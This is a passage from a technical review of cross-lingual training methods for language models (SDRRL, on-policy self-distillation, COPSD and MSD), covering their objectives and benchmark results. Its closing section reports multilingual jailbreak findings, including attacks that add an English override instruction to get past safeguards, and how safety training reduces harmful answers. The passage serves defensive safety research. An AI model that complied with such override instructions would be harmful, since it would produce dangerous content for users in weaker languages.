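L = Σ over the six parts d of [ (1 / |D_d|) · Σ ℓ(x, y) ],

where D_d is the set of examples in part d, |D_d| is how many it contains, and ℓ(x, y) measures how improbable the model finds answer y to question x. At each position in the answer, this amounts to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

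Dividing by |D_d| averages the loss within each part, so a small part counts as much as a large one. The translation and completion exercises supply two of the six terms, although they come from a parallel corpus of only 1,000 sentence pairs. If the training code follows the published formula, this corpus has a substantial influence on training despite its size.

The model learns only from finished answers here, not from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers trained a separate model for each target language.

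### The 2024 results

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is now several generations old. The 14 target languages were Czech, Danish, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Finnish, Hungarian, Norwegian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Slovenian, Vietnamese and Polish. Besides Belebele and the FLORES translation test, Zhang and colleagues used XL-SUM, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, and MKQA, which asks factual questions with short answers. XL-SUM covered six of the languages and MKQA nine.

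BLEU, the main score for translation, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. The scores for summaries and short answers also count overlapping words. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives averages.

| Test | English-only fine-tuning | Translate-then-fine-tune | SDRRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, target languages | 45.58 | 48.28 | 50.58 |
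| Belebele, English | 65.39 | 64.61 | 66.29 |
| FLORES, into English (BLEU) | 24.75 | 23.39 | 30.64 |
| FLORES, from English (BLEU) | 20.64 | 24.68 | 29.16 |
| XL-SUM, target languages | 8.42 | 15.87 | 16.18 |
| MKQA, target languages | 36.48 | 37.95 | 39.38 |

On Belebele, SDRRL scored 5.0 points higher than English-only fine-tuning, but training on ordinary translated data was enough to gain 2.7 points. The next-best method, cross-lingual instruction tuning, trains the model to respond in the target language to English text. It scored 49.09, about 1.5 points below SDRRL. Belebele has about 900 questions per language, so chance alone can easily move the score in any one language by a point or two. SDRRL's lead is more persuasive because it scored highest in all 14 languages.

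It also avoided most of the loss in English performance. After training on Japanese, the model scored 65.13% in English, compared with 65.39% after English-only fine-tuning and 61.01% after training on ordinary translated data. The average English gain of 0.9 points is too small to count as a real improvement, so it is safer to conclude only that English did not get worse.

The translation gains look larger but vary widely. From English into Danish, the BLEU score was 21.91 with English-only fine-tuning and 39.00 with SDRRL. Into Portuguese, which the model already translated well, the score rose from 43.06 to 43.36.

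On the two writing tests that don't involve translation, SDRRL scored only slightly higher than translate-then-fine-tune, by 0.3 points on summarisation and 1.4 on question answering. Much of the question-answering gain comes from Japanese, and without it the average gain drops to 0.9. The evidence that SDRRL improves general writing in the target language is therefore weaker than its translation scores suggest.

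Zhang and colleagues also show three answers from before and after training. In Slovenian, the original model described Charles II as a French king who reigned from 1685, while the trained model correctly described him as an English king who reigned from 1660 to 1685. The Bulgarian answer about ice ages improved more in fluency than in accuracy. The original was garbled, and the new one is fluent but claims that the cooling happens over decades or centuries, when a glacial period takes many thousands of years to develop.

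### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers removed the components one at a time to find out what each contributes. In the table below, comprehension is the Belebele average, and generation is the mean of the scores for translation from English, summarisation and question answering. The table also includes translate-then-fine-tune, with its scores averaged in the same way.

| Version | Comprehension, target languages | Generation, target languages | Comprehension, English |
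|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDRRL | 50.58 | 28.24 | 66.29 |
| Dataset answers in place of the model's own | 48.59 | 25.16 | 65.10 |
| No mixed-language question–answer pairs | 49.56 | 26.15 | 65.93 |
| No parallel corpus | 50.41 | 26.61 | 66.01 |
| No word swapping | 50.37 | 27.13 | 65.94 |
| Parallel corpus only | 41.25 | 17.89 | 61.61 |
| Translate-then-fine-tune | 48.28 | 26.17 | 64.61 |

Replacing the model's own answers lowers scores in every column more than any other change except training on the parallel corpus alone. Without those answers, SDRRL is barely better than translate-then-fine-tune at comprehension and worse at generation, even though it still has the mixed pairs, the swapped words and the parallel corpus. This is the paper's best evidence for self-distillation itself.

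The parallel corpus hardly affects comprehension but helps generation a good deal. Without it, SDRRL's generation score is only 0.4 points above that of translate-then-fine-tune, compared with 2.1 points for the full method. Training on the corpus alone produces by far the worst scores in the table. Removing each of the four components separately lowers the generation score by amounts that add up to almost eight points, far more than the full method's 2.1-point advantage. The components therefore seem to depend on one another, so one can't divide the gain neatly among them.

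Translation tests also favour SDRRL because its training includes explicit exercises in translating between English and the target language, which is the task FLORES tests. Translate-then-fine-tune, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has no such exercises. *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as 32 sentence pairs brought out strong translation ability, and SDRRL uses 1,000. FLORES accounts for almost three quarters of SDRRL's advantage in the generation average, so a fairer comparison would give every method the same 1,000 pairs.

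The researchers also report COMET, a second measure of translation quality that needs even more caution. COMET scores come from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. When translating from English, SDRRL scored 84.39, against 80.50 for translate-then-fine-tune. But COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, the estimator that selected the training data, and this can inflate results. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained translation models on data chosen by different estimators. Each estimator, along with related scores, tended to favour the model trained on its own selection.

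At least part of the improvement from filtering was real, however. In English-to-Chinese translation, choosing data with CometKiwi instead of at random raised the COMET score from 76.78 to 79.28 and BLEU, which counts matching words, from 21.70 to 26.16. For SDRRL too, the BLEU results are the safer guide. Zhang and colleagues say that the rival methods used the same translation system, but they don't say whether those methods' data passed through the same filter.

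### Why might a model's own answers be easier to learn from?

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of the model's internal representations. An answer the model wrote in English reflects how it already represents the subject in that language, so training on the answer and its translation should require less change to those representations than training on an answer from another source.

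Each word of a training answer adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Suppose the model gives the next word of its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the next word of the dataset's answer a probability of 0.05. The first adds about 0.5 to the loss and the second about 3.0. Training therefore pushes the model much harder towards the dataset's wording, and part of that push teaches it to imitate another writer's style. When the answer is the model's own, a larger share of the loss should come from what the model needs to learn, such as recognising the Hungarian question or producing the Hungarian words.

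This would also explain why English holds up better. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability change it less, and the English score fell from 66.29 to 65.10 when dataset answers replaced the model's own. But the explanation only partly works for the target language, because the wording there comes from NLLB. A translated answer keeps the model's choice of facts, their order and the amount of detail, but only the two combinations with English answers keep the model's exact wording.

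The ablation doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the model's own style or from variety, because replacing the model's answers also reduces the number of answer sources from two to one. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding answers from a different model of similar ability to the reduced training set. If the benefit remained, variety would be the likely cause; otherwise, the model's own style would be.

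A two-dimensional plot of the model's representations adds little evidence. Zhang and colleagues took the activation at the end of each question and used t-SNE to reduce it to a point on the plot. After training, questions with the same meaning in two languages lay closer together. But t-SNE mainly preserves close neighbours and can distort larger distances, so the plot can't show how much closer the original activations became. The activations also came from the final layer, whereas studies by Wendler and others found the strongest signs of shared representations in the middle layers. Even if the activations did move closer together, that would not show that the change caused the higher scores.

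### Other models, other languages and the limits of translation

The method also worked on SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model designed for Southeast Asian languages, which Zhang and colleagues tested in Indonesian, Thai and Khmer. Averaged over the four tests, SDRRL scored 33.01 in the target languages, compared with 29.01 for English-only fine-tuning and 30.62 for the best rival method. The English average rose slightly, from 35.89 to 36.68, while the three rivals each lost at least two points. The published translation averages leave out Thai, but including it would barely change the gain.

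French worked less well than English as the source language. For Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, SDRRL improved comprehension by 6.29 points with English answers but by only 2.94 with French ones. Generation improved by 5.31 points with English answers and 1.77 with French. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 2 being weaker in French and NLLB translating less well from it. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so SDRRL may depend on a strong source language, good translation from it, or both.

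That dependence matters most for languages with little text, and the main experiment hardly tested them. Llama 2 was weak in the 14 target languages, but most of them are well represented on the web. Kunz's figures for FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text, show that they have far more text than truly low-resource languages.

| Language | Text in FineWeb-2 | Target language in the Llama 2 experiment |
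|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 349 GB | Yes |
| Ukrainian | 255 GB | Yes |
| Czech | 206 GB | Yes |
| Hungarian | 200 GB | Yes |
| Swahili | 3.1 GB | No |
| Javanese | 0.78 GB | No |
| Zulu | 0.49 GB | No |

A translation system can learn to write Czech or Hungarian well, even if Llama 2 did not, because so much text is available in those languages. For Javanese or Zulu, the translator may be nearly as weak as the student, and a threshold of 0.8 is only useful if the quality estimator works well in that language. Zhang and colleagues' closest test of a low-resource language was probably Khmer, in the SeaLLM experiment. The Khmer score on Belebele rose from 32.56% to 33.67%, where guessing would give 25%, and a gain that small could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that extremely low-resource languages may need a larger vocabulary or further pre-training.

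SDRRL doesn't remove the cultural bias of translated data either, and may make it worse, because it is designed to make the model answer as it would in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model aligned to English might follow English social norms when it replies in an African language. Their tests probably wouldn't reveal this, because Belebele and FLORES contain the same material in every language. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier research in which models tuned on translated data did well on tests translated from English but less well on tests written in the target language. It might help to rewrite the questions for each culture before the model answers them, as Mora and colleagues did. But their answers came from a larger model writing directly in the target language, so the results may not carry over to SDRRL.

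Qin and colleagues, who use SDRRL as a baseline for safety training, argue that producing translated answers by hand or through a translation service is costly and can introduce errors, which limits the use of this approach in low-resource languages. On-policy self-distillation doesn't need translated answers because the student writes its own answers in the target language.

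## How can a model that sees the English version correct its own attempts in another language?

On-policy self-distillation replaces SDRRL's translated answers with the student's own attempts in the target language. The teacher, which also has the English version, only scores each attempt token by token.

Three groups published versions of the general method in January 2026 and tested them on English tasks. The versions differ mainly in the teacher's privileged context. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a mathematics problem. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave it an expert's answer to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave it feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a crashed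 program. Later that year, *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced COPSD, which added an English translation of the question to the privileged context.

### The training objective

For each question, training measures the divergence between teacher and student at every position in the student's answer and takes the average. Lightly adapted from Zhao and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

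L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) · Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, c, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n) ) ].

- **x** is the question, and **c** is the privileged context that only the teacher sees.
- **y** is the answer the student writes when given x alone, and **|y|** is its length in tokens.
- **y_<n** is the part of that answer before position n.
- **p_S** and **p_T** are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token.
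- **D** is a divergence, such as forward or reverse KL.
- **θ** stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and **E** for an average over the training questions and the student's answers to them.

Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, as Hübotter and colleagues point out, the loss could fall because the teacher drifted towards the student and began to ignore the context. Zhao and colleagues go further and freeze the teacher's parameters at their values before training. Shenfeld and colleagues set the teacher's parameters to a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student improves.

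Suppose a Swahili problem is to find how many mangoes Amina has left after she gives Juma 5 of her 12. The student misreads the verb and writes "12 + 5 = 17". The teacher also has the English question. The table shows invented probabilities for the first three tokens, with only two possible tokens at each position.

| Student wrote | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Forward KL |
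|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | "12" 0.90, "5" 0.10 | "12" 0.95, "5" 0.05 | 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.017 |
| + | "+" 0.60, "−" 0.40 | "+" 0.05, "−" 0.95 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.698 |
| 5 | "5" 0.80, "12" 0.20 | "5" 0.90, "12" 0.10 | 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.037 |

The average is about 0.25, and the plus sign accounts for 93% of the total. Training therefore mostly moves probability from "+" to "−" after "12" and barely changes the rest. Marking the whole answer wrong would not show which token to change.

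At the third position, the teacher has to continue from "12 +", which it would rarely have written itself. It may well favour "5" there and "17" later, only because they continue the sum. Zhao and colleagues noticed a similar effect in long answers, where later tokens become predictable from what the student has already written. Letting the student write 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 did not consistently improve results.

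The groups chose different divergences. Zhao and colleagues found forward KL clearly better. On one mathematics contest, it raised their smallest model's score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps, while reverse KL reached 37.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Hübotter and colleagues preferred the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average. COPSD uses reverse KL but otherwise copies most of Zhao and colleagues' settings. Liu and colleagues don't report trying forward KL.

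A few words can dominate the loss. In Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, stylistic words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so" had an average divergence of 0.85, compared with 0.14 for mathematical terms. The researchers therefore capped the contribution of each vocabulary entry, which kept performance from collapsing during training. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the formula with a cap of 0.05. The cap can also suppress useful corrections. In the mango example, the term for the minus sign is 0.82, far above the cap. Small changes in the student's probabilities no longer alter a term once it reaches the cap, so the most important correction in the example would provide no training signal of its own.

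### Why train on the student's own text?

SDRRL trains the student off-policy on translated answers, which rarely contain the student's own half-finished mistakes, such as "12 +" in a problem that calls for subtraction. The student therefore can't learn much from these answers about recovering from such mistakes. On-policy training includes them.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the teacher the same and changing only the text. The model had to choose the right software tool for a user's request. Training offline on the teacher's answers, or on its probabilities along those answers, worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but not as well as on-policy training. On-policy training also did less damage to the model's other abilities, even when the model learned three skills one after another. These experiments were in English. Nobody has yet shown the same advantage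 for mathematics in weaker languages, because Liu and colleagues did not compare COPSD with SDRRL or with any other training on translated solutions.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed about 2.5 times as much computation for this method as for ordinary fine-tuning, and about four times as much time. At each step, the student has to write a new answer one token at a time, although the teacher can score the whole answer in parallel. Comparing the student and teacher across the full vocabulary also takes a lot of memory. Hübotter and colleagues reduced this by comparing only the student's most likely tokens, for example the top 100, plus one term for all the others. SDRRL, by contrast, produces its translations once, before training begins.

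On-policy self-distillation looks much cheaper beside reinforcement learning. The usual comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks whether the final result is right. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

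Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers are wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. This is a serious obstacle in weak languages, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 85% of groups.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation did about as well as GRPO, although it used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem and GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. On three English-language mathematics contests, self-distillation raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO peaked at 37.7%. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues' claim that self-distillation matches or beats GRPO depends on picking the best checkpoint (a saved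 stage of training) for each test. After 100 steps of self-distillation, those two models scored 61.4% and 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's peaks of 62.7% and 64.0%.

Developers can use both. *VASPO* (2026) describes them as complementary signals about the same text, one a checked outcome and the other a set of next-token probabilities. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines them by taking the reward and subtracting a multiple of the divergence.

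### COPSD

Liu and colleagues took 500 English mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate the problems, but not the solutions, into 17 African languages. In the objective above, x is the translated problem, and the privileged context c is the English problem and its English solution. The teacher is given both x and c and is prompted to solve the translated problem in the target language.

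Qwen3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to slip into English while doing so. To prevent this, the researchers began the reasoning with a sentence in the target language, in both training and testing. The Swahili one means "As requested, I will begin thinking in Swahili." Both student and teacher get this sentence. Without it, a higher score might only mean that the model had learned to reason in English when given a Swahili question. The results therefore measure reasoning in the target language, and may be lower than the model could reach if allowed to reason in English.

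They trained a separate model for each language at three sizes, 51 in all, with a frozen teacher. Each student trained for 100 steps, generating one answer of up to 2,048 tokens per question. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO for 500 steps, with eight answers per question of up to 16,000 tokens each.

The main test was AfriMGSM, a human translation of MGSM with 250 problems in each of the 17 languages. The score was Pass@12, the share of problems for which at least one of 12 answers was right. This is more generous than scoring a single answer, which is what a user would get.

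| Pass@12 with answers of up to 4,096 tokens | Original model | GRPO | COPSD | Languages where COPSD alone scored highest | Languages where COPSD fell below the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.11% | 9.18% | 15.53% | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.20% | 19.36% | 20.61% | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.41% | 19.22% | 23.55% | 12 | 2 |

The result for the smallest model is convincing because the model improved in every language but Igbo, where its score stayed at 3.6%. Its Swahili score rose from 14.8% to 26.0% and its Lingala score from 11.2% to 23.6%.

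On the middle model, however, COPSD lowered scores in Ewe, Kinyarwanda, Sesotho, Vai and Xhosa, with the largest drops in Vai (18.0% to 12.8%) and Xhosa (18.4% to 14.0%). GRPO also beat COPSD in Hausa and tied with it in Shona and Yoruba. The average gain was 1.4 points, but more than a third of the total gain came from Amharic, and without it the average falls to just under one point. With 250 problems per language, a difference of two or three points in a single language could easily be due to chance, so these results are weak evidence that COPSD improves a model of this size.

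The largest model improved in most languages, with large gains in Ewe (9.6% to 22.4%) and Zulu (16.0% to 27.6%). It got worse in Kinyarwanda and in Swahili, its best language by far, where its score fell from 69.2% to 66.8%. GRPO scored higher than COPSD in Swahili, Sesotho and Vai and tied with it in Igbo.

The way Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints favours both trained versions over the original model. For each language and method, they picked the checkpoint with the best AfriMGSM score with answers limited to 1,024 tokens, then tested it on the same problems with longer limits. GRPO's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. GRPO appeared to gain about two points at every model size at 1,024 tokens, but almost nothing at 4,096. COPSD's gains at 4,096 tokens were 6.4, 1.4 and 4.1 points, so selection alone probably can't explain the results for the smallest and largest models.

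The comparison with GRPO is also uneven. GRPO learned only from the final number, while COPSD's teacher had a complete worked solution. GRPO also trained on answers of up to 16,000 tokens, but the test cut answers off at 4,096. The experiment shows that GRPO with these settings does little for weak languages, but not how it would do with access to the same English solutions.

Some of COPSD's gain comes from models completing more of their answers in the required format. The test counts an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box before running out of tokens. During training, the share of correctly formatted answers correlated with the score, with an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.84 depending on model size. COPSD also reduced repetition, a common failure when models reason in their weaker languages. These changes make a model more useful, but they don't necessarily make it better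 at arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues found larger gains on PolyMath, a harder test, with the 4-billion-parameter model. On problems of medium difficulty, COPSD raised Pass@12 by 32.0 points in Swahili, 32.8 in Telugu and 15.2 in Bengali. Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Spanish improved less. On AfriMGSM, the same size of model had gained only 0.8 points in Swahili. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so loops and unfinished answers may lower the original model's score more on PolyMath, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Translated mathematics tests also have reliability problems.

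### Does the teacher need the solution?

Liu and colleagues always gave COPSD's teacher both an English translation and a worked solution, so we can't tell from their results which one helps. This matters because a more powerful model than the one being trained wrote the solutions, as Zhao and colleagues note of the same collection. COPSD is meant to transfer the student's own English ability, and it does so if the translation is enough. But if the gains depend on the solutions, COPSD is partly distillation from the more powerful model. MSD, the method for refusals, gives its teacher no reference answer.

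The studies that separate these effects used only English mathematics. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with a solution to a different problem, and added a warning not to treat it as a hint. They changed nothing else. The table gives the average share of correct answers over three mathematics contests.

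| Model | Original | Teacher sees the right solution | Teacher sees another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The unrelated solution worked at least as well, and for the largest model it worked much better. (The larger models have lower starting scores because the researchers tested them without Qwen3's long reasoning, called thinking mode.) So the teacher doesn't need to be given the answer to be useful. A worked example in its prompt changes how it writes mathematics in general, including its notation, reasoning steps and when it stops, and the student can learn from those changes.

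The results depend on which example the teacher's prompt contains. Examples from other areas of mathematics helped on algebra about as much as algebra examples did, but physics examples led to lower scores and many endless, repetitive answers. With no example, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 18.7% to 0.8%. This is odd, because a teacher and student with identical inputs and parameters would have nothing to learn from each other. Presumably some small difference in the prompts or the scoring remained, and training amplified it. Giving the teacher only the final answer led to a score of 15.3%, still below the original model's.

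Unlike the larger models, the smallest model improved even when its teacher saw only the problem. In that experiment, the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, so the teacher had an advantage even without extra information. Zhao and colleagues used the same setup, so some of the benefit they attributed to the solutions may have come from thinking mode.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built SDRRL, measured the solution's contribution more directly in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six versions of the privileged context with the same answer, ranging from the answer alone (13 tokens on average) to a full record of the reasoning (4,916). They compared training on each version with training in which the teacher got no reference. The teacher was again in thinking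 mode and the student was not.

On problems like those in training, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 2.4 with either the bare answer or the full record. It gained the most, 3.1 points, with a short, polished solution. That was 1.3 points more than with no reference (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2.0 points with the full record after 50 steps, but by step 100 it scored below its starting point with or without a reference.

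In these experiments, the solution adds between zero and a couple of points, and much of the gain comes from other sources. COPSD may differ in two ways. Its student and teacher both use thinking mode, so its gains can't come from a difference in mode. Its privileged context also clarifies what the question means, which a model that reads English doesn't need for an English question. A student that misreads a Twi question lacks information that the translation supplies, and an unrelated worked example can't show the teacher whether Amina gave her mangoes away or received them.

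I expect the translation to matter most in languages the model reads badly. But some of COPSD's effects, such as better formatting and less repetition, are what I would expect from a general change in the teacher's behaviour. Researchers could settle the question by running COPSD in separate runs with the translation alone, the solution alone, and an English solution to a different problem. Using the translation alone would also be the most useful in practice, because developers could then train on English questions that have no reference solutions.

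### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

A teacher that already has the solution has little need to check its work. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites research by Kaur and colleagues in which this kind of training degraded thinking models by suppressing verification and self-correction. The training objective makes it easy to pass the teacher's habits on to the student. As *iSDFT* (2026) points out, the objective treats the teacher's full set of probabilities as the target at every position, rather than as a hint about which way to adjust the student.

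Zhang, Chow and colleagues reproduced the damage. Students that wrote direct answers during training later reasoned better in thinking mode. When students wrote long thinking-mode answers during training instead, the gains after 50 steps turned into losses, in both Qwen3 and SmolLM3. Both setups used the same problems, references and tests. However, the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, so the longer answers also changed how much of the text received feedback, and the experiment doesn't isolate thinking mode as the cause.

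Their results also cast doubt on the explanation. The teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which often introduce a correction, but it did so for direct answers too, where training helped. When the researchers weakened the training signal at those words, the students used them about as often as before. Lost self-correction may be part of the problem, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the cause.

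Shorter reasoning isn't a reliable sign of damage either. Hübotter and colleagues report that self-distillation achieved higher accuracy than GRPO with answers up to 11 times shorter. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation from the same data raised it from 31.2% to 43.7%, even though the answers became about 9% shorter.

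Self-distillation works poorly when the model is weak. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from it than from ordinary fine-tuning, while self-distillation beat fine-tuning by four points for a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues warn that if a problem is too hard for the model, even seeing the solution won't make it a useful teacher. They also found that performance can collapse if training continues beyond 100 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a smaller problem, in which the student copies phrases that only make sense with the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text...". They suppressed most of these by ignoring the first few tokens during training.

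These findings all come from English tasks. In the cross-lingual setting, COPSD lowered scores in some languages, and longer training also led to a decline. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models reached their best scores within a few steps and then slowly got worse, while the smallest model levelled off. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models write the target language too poorly to provide a lasting signal, so further training fits the teacher's mistakes. The decline may also come from using thinking mode for the students' answers, which did harm in English. Liu and colleagues need that mode because the sentence they use to set the language goes at the start of the reasoning. The share of correctly formatted answers fell along with the scores, so at least some of the decline may be due to models failing to finish their answers rather than losing mathematical ability.

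Liu and colleagues report each model's results only in the language it was trained on, so the results don't show whether 100 steps of training in Zulu weakened the model's English reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did check for this with SDRRL.

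## Can refusals be transferred in the same way?

Refusals should be easier to transfer than mathematical reasoning, because they are short and repetitive and the teacher doesn't need a worked solution. Qin and colleagues tested this idea with Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), published in May 2026 and later revised. The on-policy version more than halved the average rate of failed answers to harmful requests in each of the four models they trained. It is less clear how far harmful answers fell in the weakest languages, or whether the models also began to refuse harmless questions.

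### Safety data the model writes itself

Deng and colleagues, who measured the safety gap in 2023, also proposed a way to close it. In their method, Self-Defence, a developer prepares a few English examples that pair harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary questions with useful ones. The model uses these to write more examples, translates everything into the target languages and trains on all of it. Apart from the first few examples, no person has to write or translate anything.

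The researchers prepared 50 English pairs, 30% of them with harmful requests. They translated all 50 into nine other languages and fine-tuned ChatGPT on the 500 pairs, including the English originals. The average unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. For deliberate attacks, in which the researchers added an English instruction designed to override the safeguards, the rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 80.92% to 60.00%.

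The safety data also made the model less useful. As Deng and colleagues raised the share of harmful requests in the training data from zero to 100%, the answers became safer, but accuracy on multilingual tests of inference and common sense fell. They suspect this happened because most of the refusals just declined and gave a brief reason, and they suggest training on fuller answers that explain the danger and discourage the user. Their usefulness test had only 180 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

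Phute and colleagues use almost the same name, Self-Defense, for a method that prompts a model to check its own answer for harm and involves no training.

Self-Defence is off-policy, like SDRRL, and both methods need answers translated into every target language. MSD needs only questions.

### What the teacher sees in MSD

In MSD, the student gets only a question in a target language such as Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The answer has to be in Bengali because the student needs to learn which Bengali words to write. The teacher gets no reference answer, so whether it refuses depends entirely on how the model responds when given the English version as well.

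In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the reply, and the student, given only the Bengali question, learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that reply. In the on-policy version, the student writes the reply and the teacher scores it, as in COPSD.

On-policy training gives the student practice at stopping after it has begun to comply with a harmful request, which off-policy training doesn't do when the teacher refuses from the first word.

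Qin and colleagues use reverse KL for on-policy training. They compared it with forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on two models, and reverse KL gave the lowest failure rates on both safety tests, though by small margins. For Llama 3, the MultiJail failure rate was 2.03% with reverse KL, 2.38% with Jensen–Shannon and 2.67% with forward KL. Zhao and colleagues had found forward KL better for mathematics. Refusals may suit reverse KL because the student only has to learn one good way to decline, whereas a mathematics problem may have many useful lines of reasoning.

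### Giving more weight to the decisive words

Only a few words in a reply determine whether it is safe. In "I'm afraid I can't help with that", replacing "afraid" with "sorry" makes no difference, but replacing "can't" with "can" turns a refusal into an offer to help. An ordinary average over the reply gives every position the same weight. MSD instead uses a weighted average, with a scheme called Dual-Perspective Safety Weighting (DPSW).

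The weight at position n is the teacher's certainty multiplied by the student's disagreement:

w_n = c_n · d_n, with c_n = 1 − H_n / ln K and d_n = 1 − s_n.

- **H_n** is the entropy of the teacher's K most likely tokens, −Σ q_i · ln q_i, where the q_i are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. It is zero if the teacher is sure of one token and ln K if all K are equally likely.
- **c_n** is therefore 1 when the teacher is completely certain and 0 when it has no preference.
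- **s_n** is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token, so **d_n** is large when the student would rarely choose it.

Training then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the reply and minimises

L = Σ_n ( w_n / Σ_m w_m ) · D_n,

where D_n is the divergence between student and teacher at position n. The table works through two positions with invented probabilities and only four candidate words, so K is 4 and ln K is 1.386.

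| | Decisive word | Choice of phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.168 | 1.280 |
| Teacher's certainty | 1 − 0.168/1.386 = 0.88 | 1 − 1.280/1.386 = 0.08 |
| Student's probability for the teacher's preferred word | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Student's disagreement | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Weight | about 0.70 | about 0.05 |

The student's predictions differ from the teacher's at both positions, but the decisive word gets 14 times the weight of the other position because the teacher gives that word a probability close to 1. In a reply with only these two positions, the decisive word would account for 93% of the total weight instead of half.

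The formula doesn't refer to safety, so it would give just as much weight to a spelling or a grammatical ending that the teacher was sure of and the student got wrong. Qin and colleagues therefore checked which words it favours in practice. They took the models' replies to 1,000 training questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not shown the weights, mark the passages that determined whether each reply was safe. Tokens in those passages had an average weight of 0.189 in Qwen3 and 0.182 in Llama 3, compared with 0.112 and 0.117 for the rest. So the weighting favours safety-related words by a factor of about 1.7 in Qwen3 and 1.6 in Llama 3, far less than in the example.

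The weighting makes a modest difference. On MultiJail, on-policy training cut Llama 3's failure rate from 21.21% to 3.33% without the weighting and to 2.03% with it. Qwen3's rate after training was 11.09% without it and 10.04% with it. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the teacher's extra context.

MSD's certainty factor reduces the influence of stylistic words but leaves large corrections at full strength, unlike the cap that Zhao and colleagues used in mathematics.

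### Four models and ten languages

Qin and colleagues trained four open models: Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. All the training questions came from XSafety and were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali.

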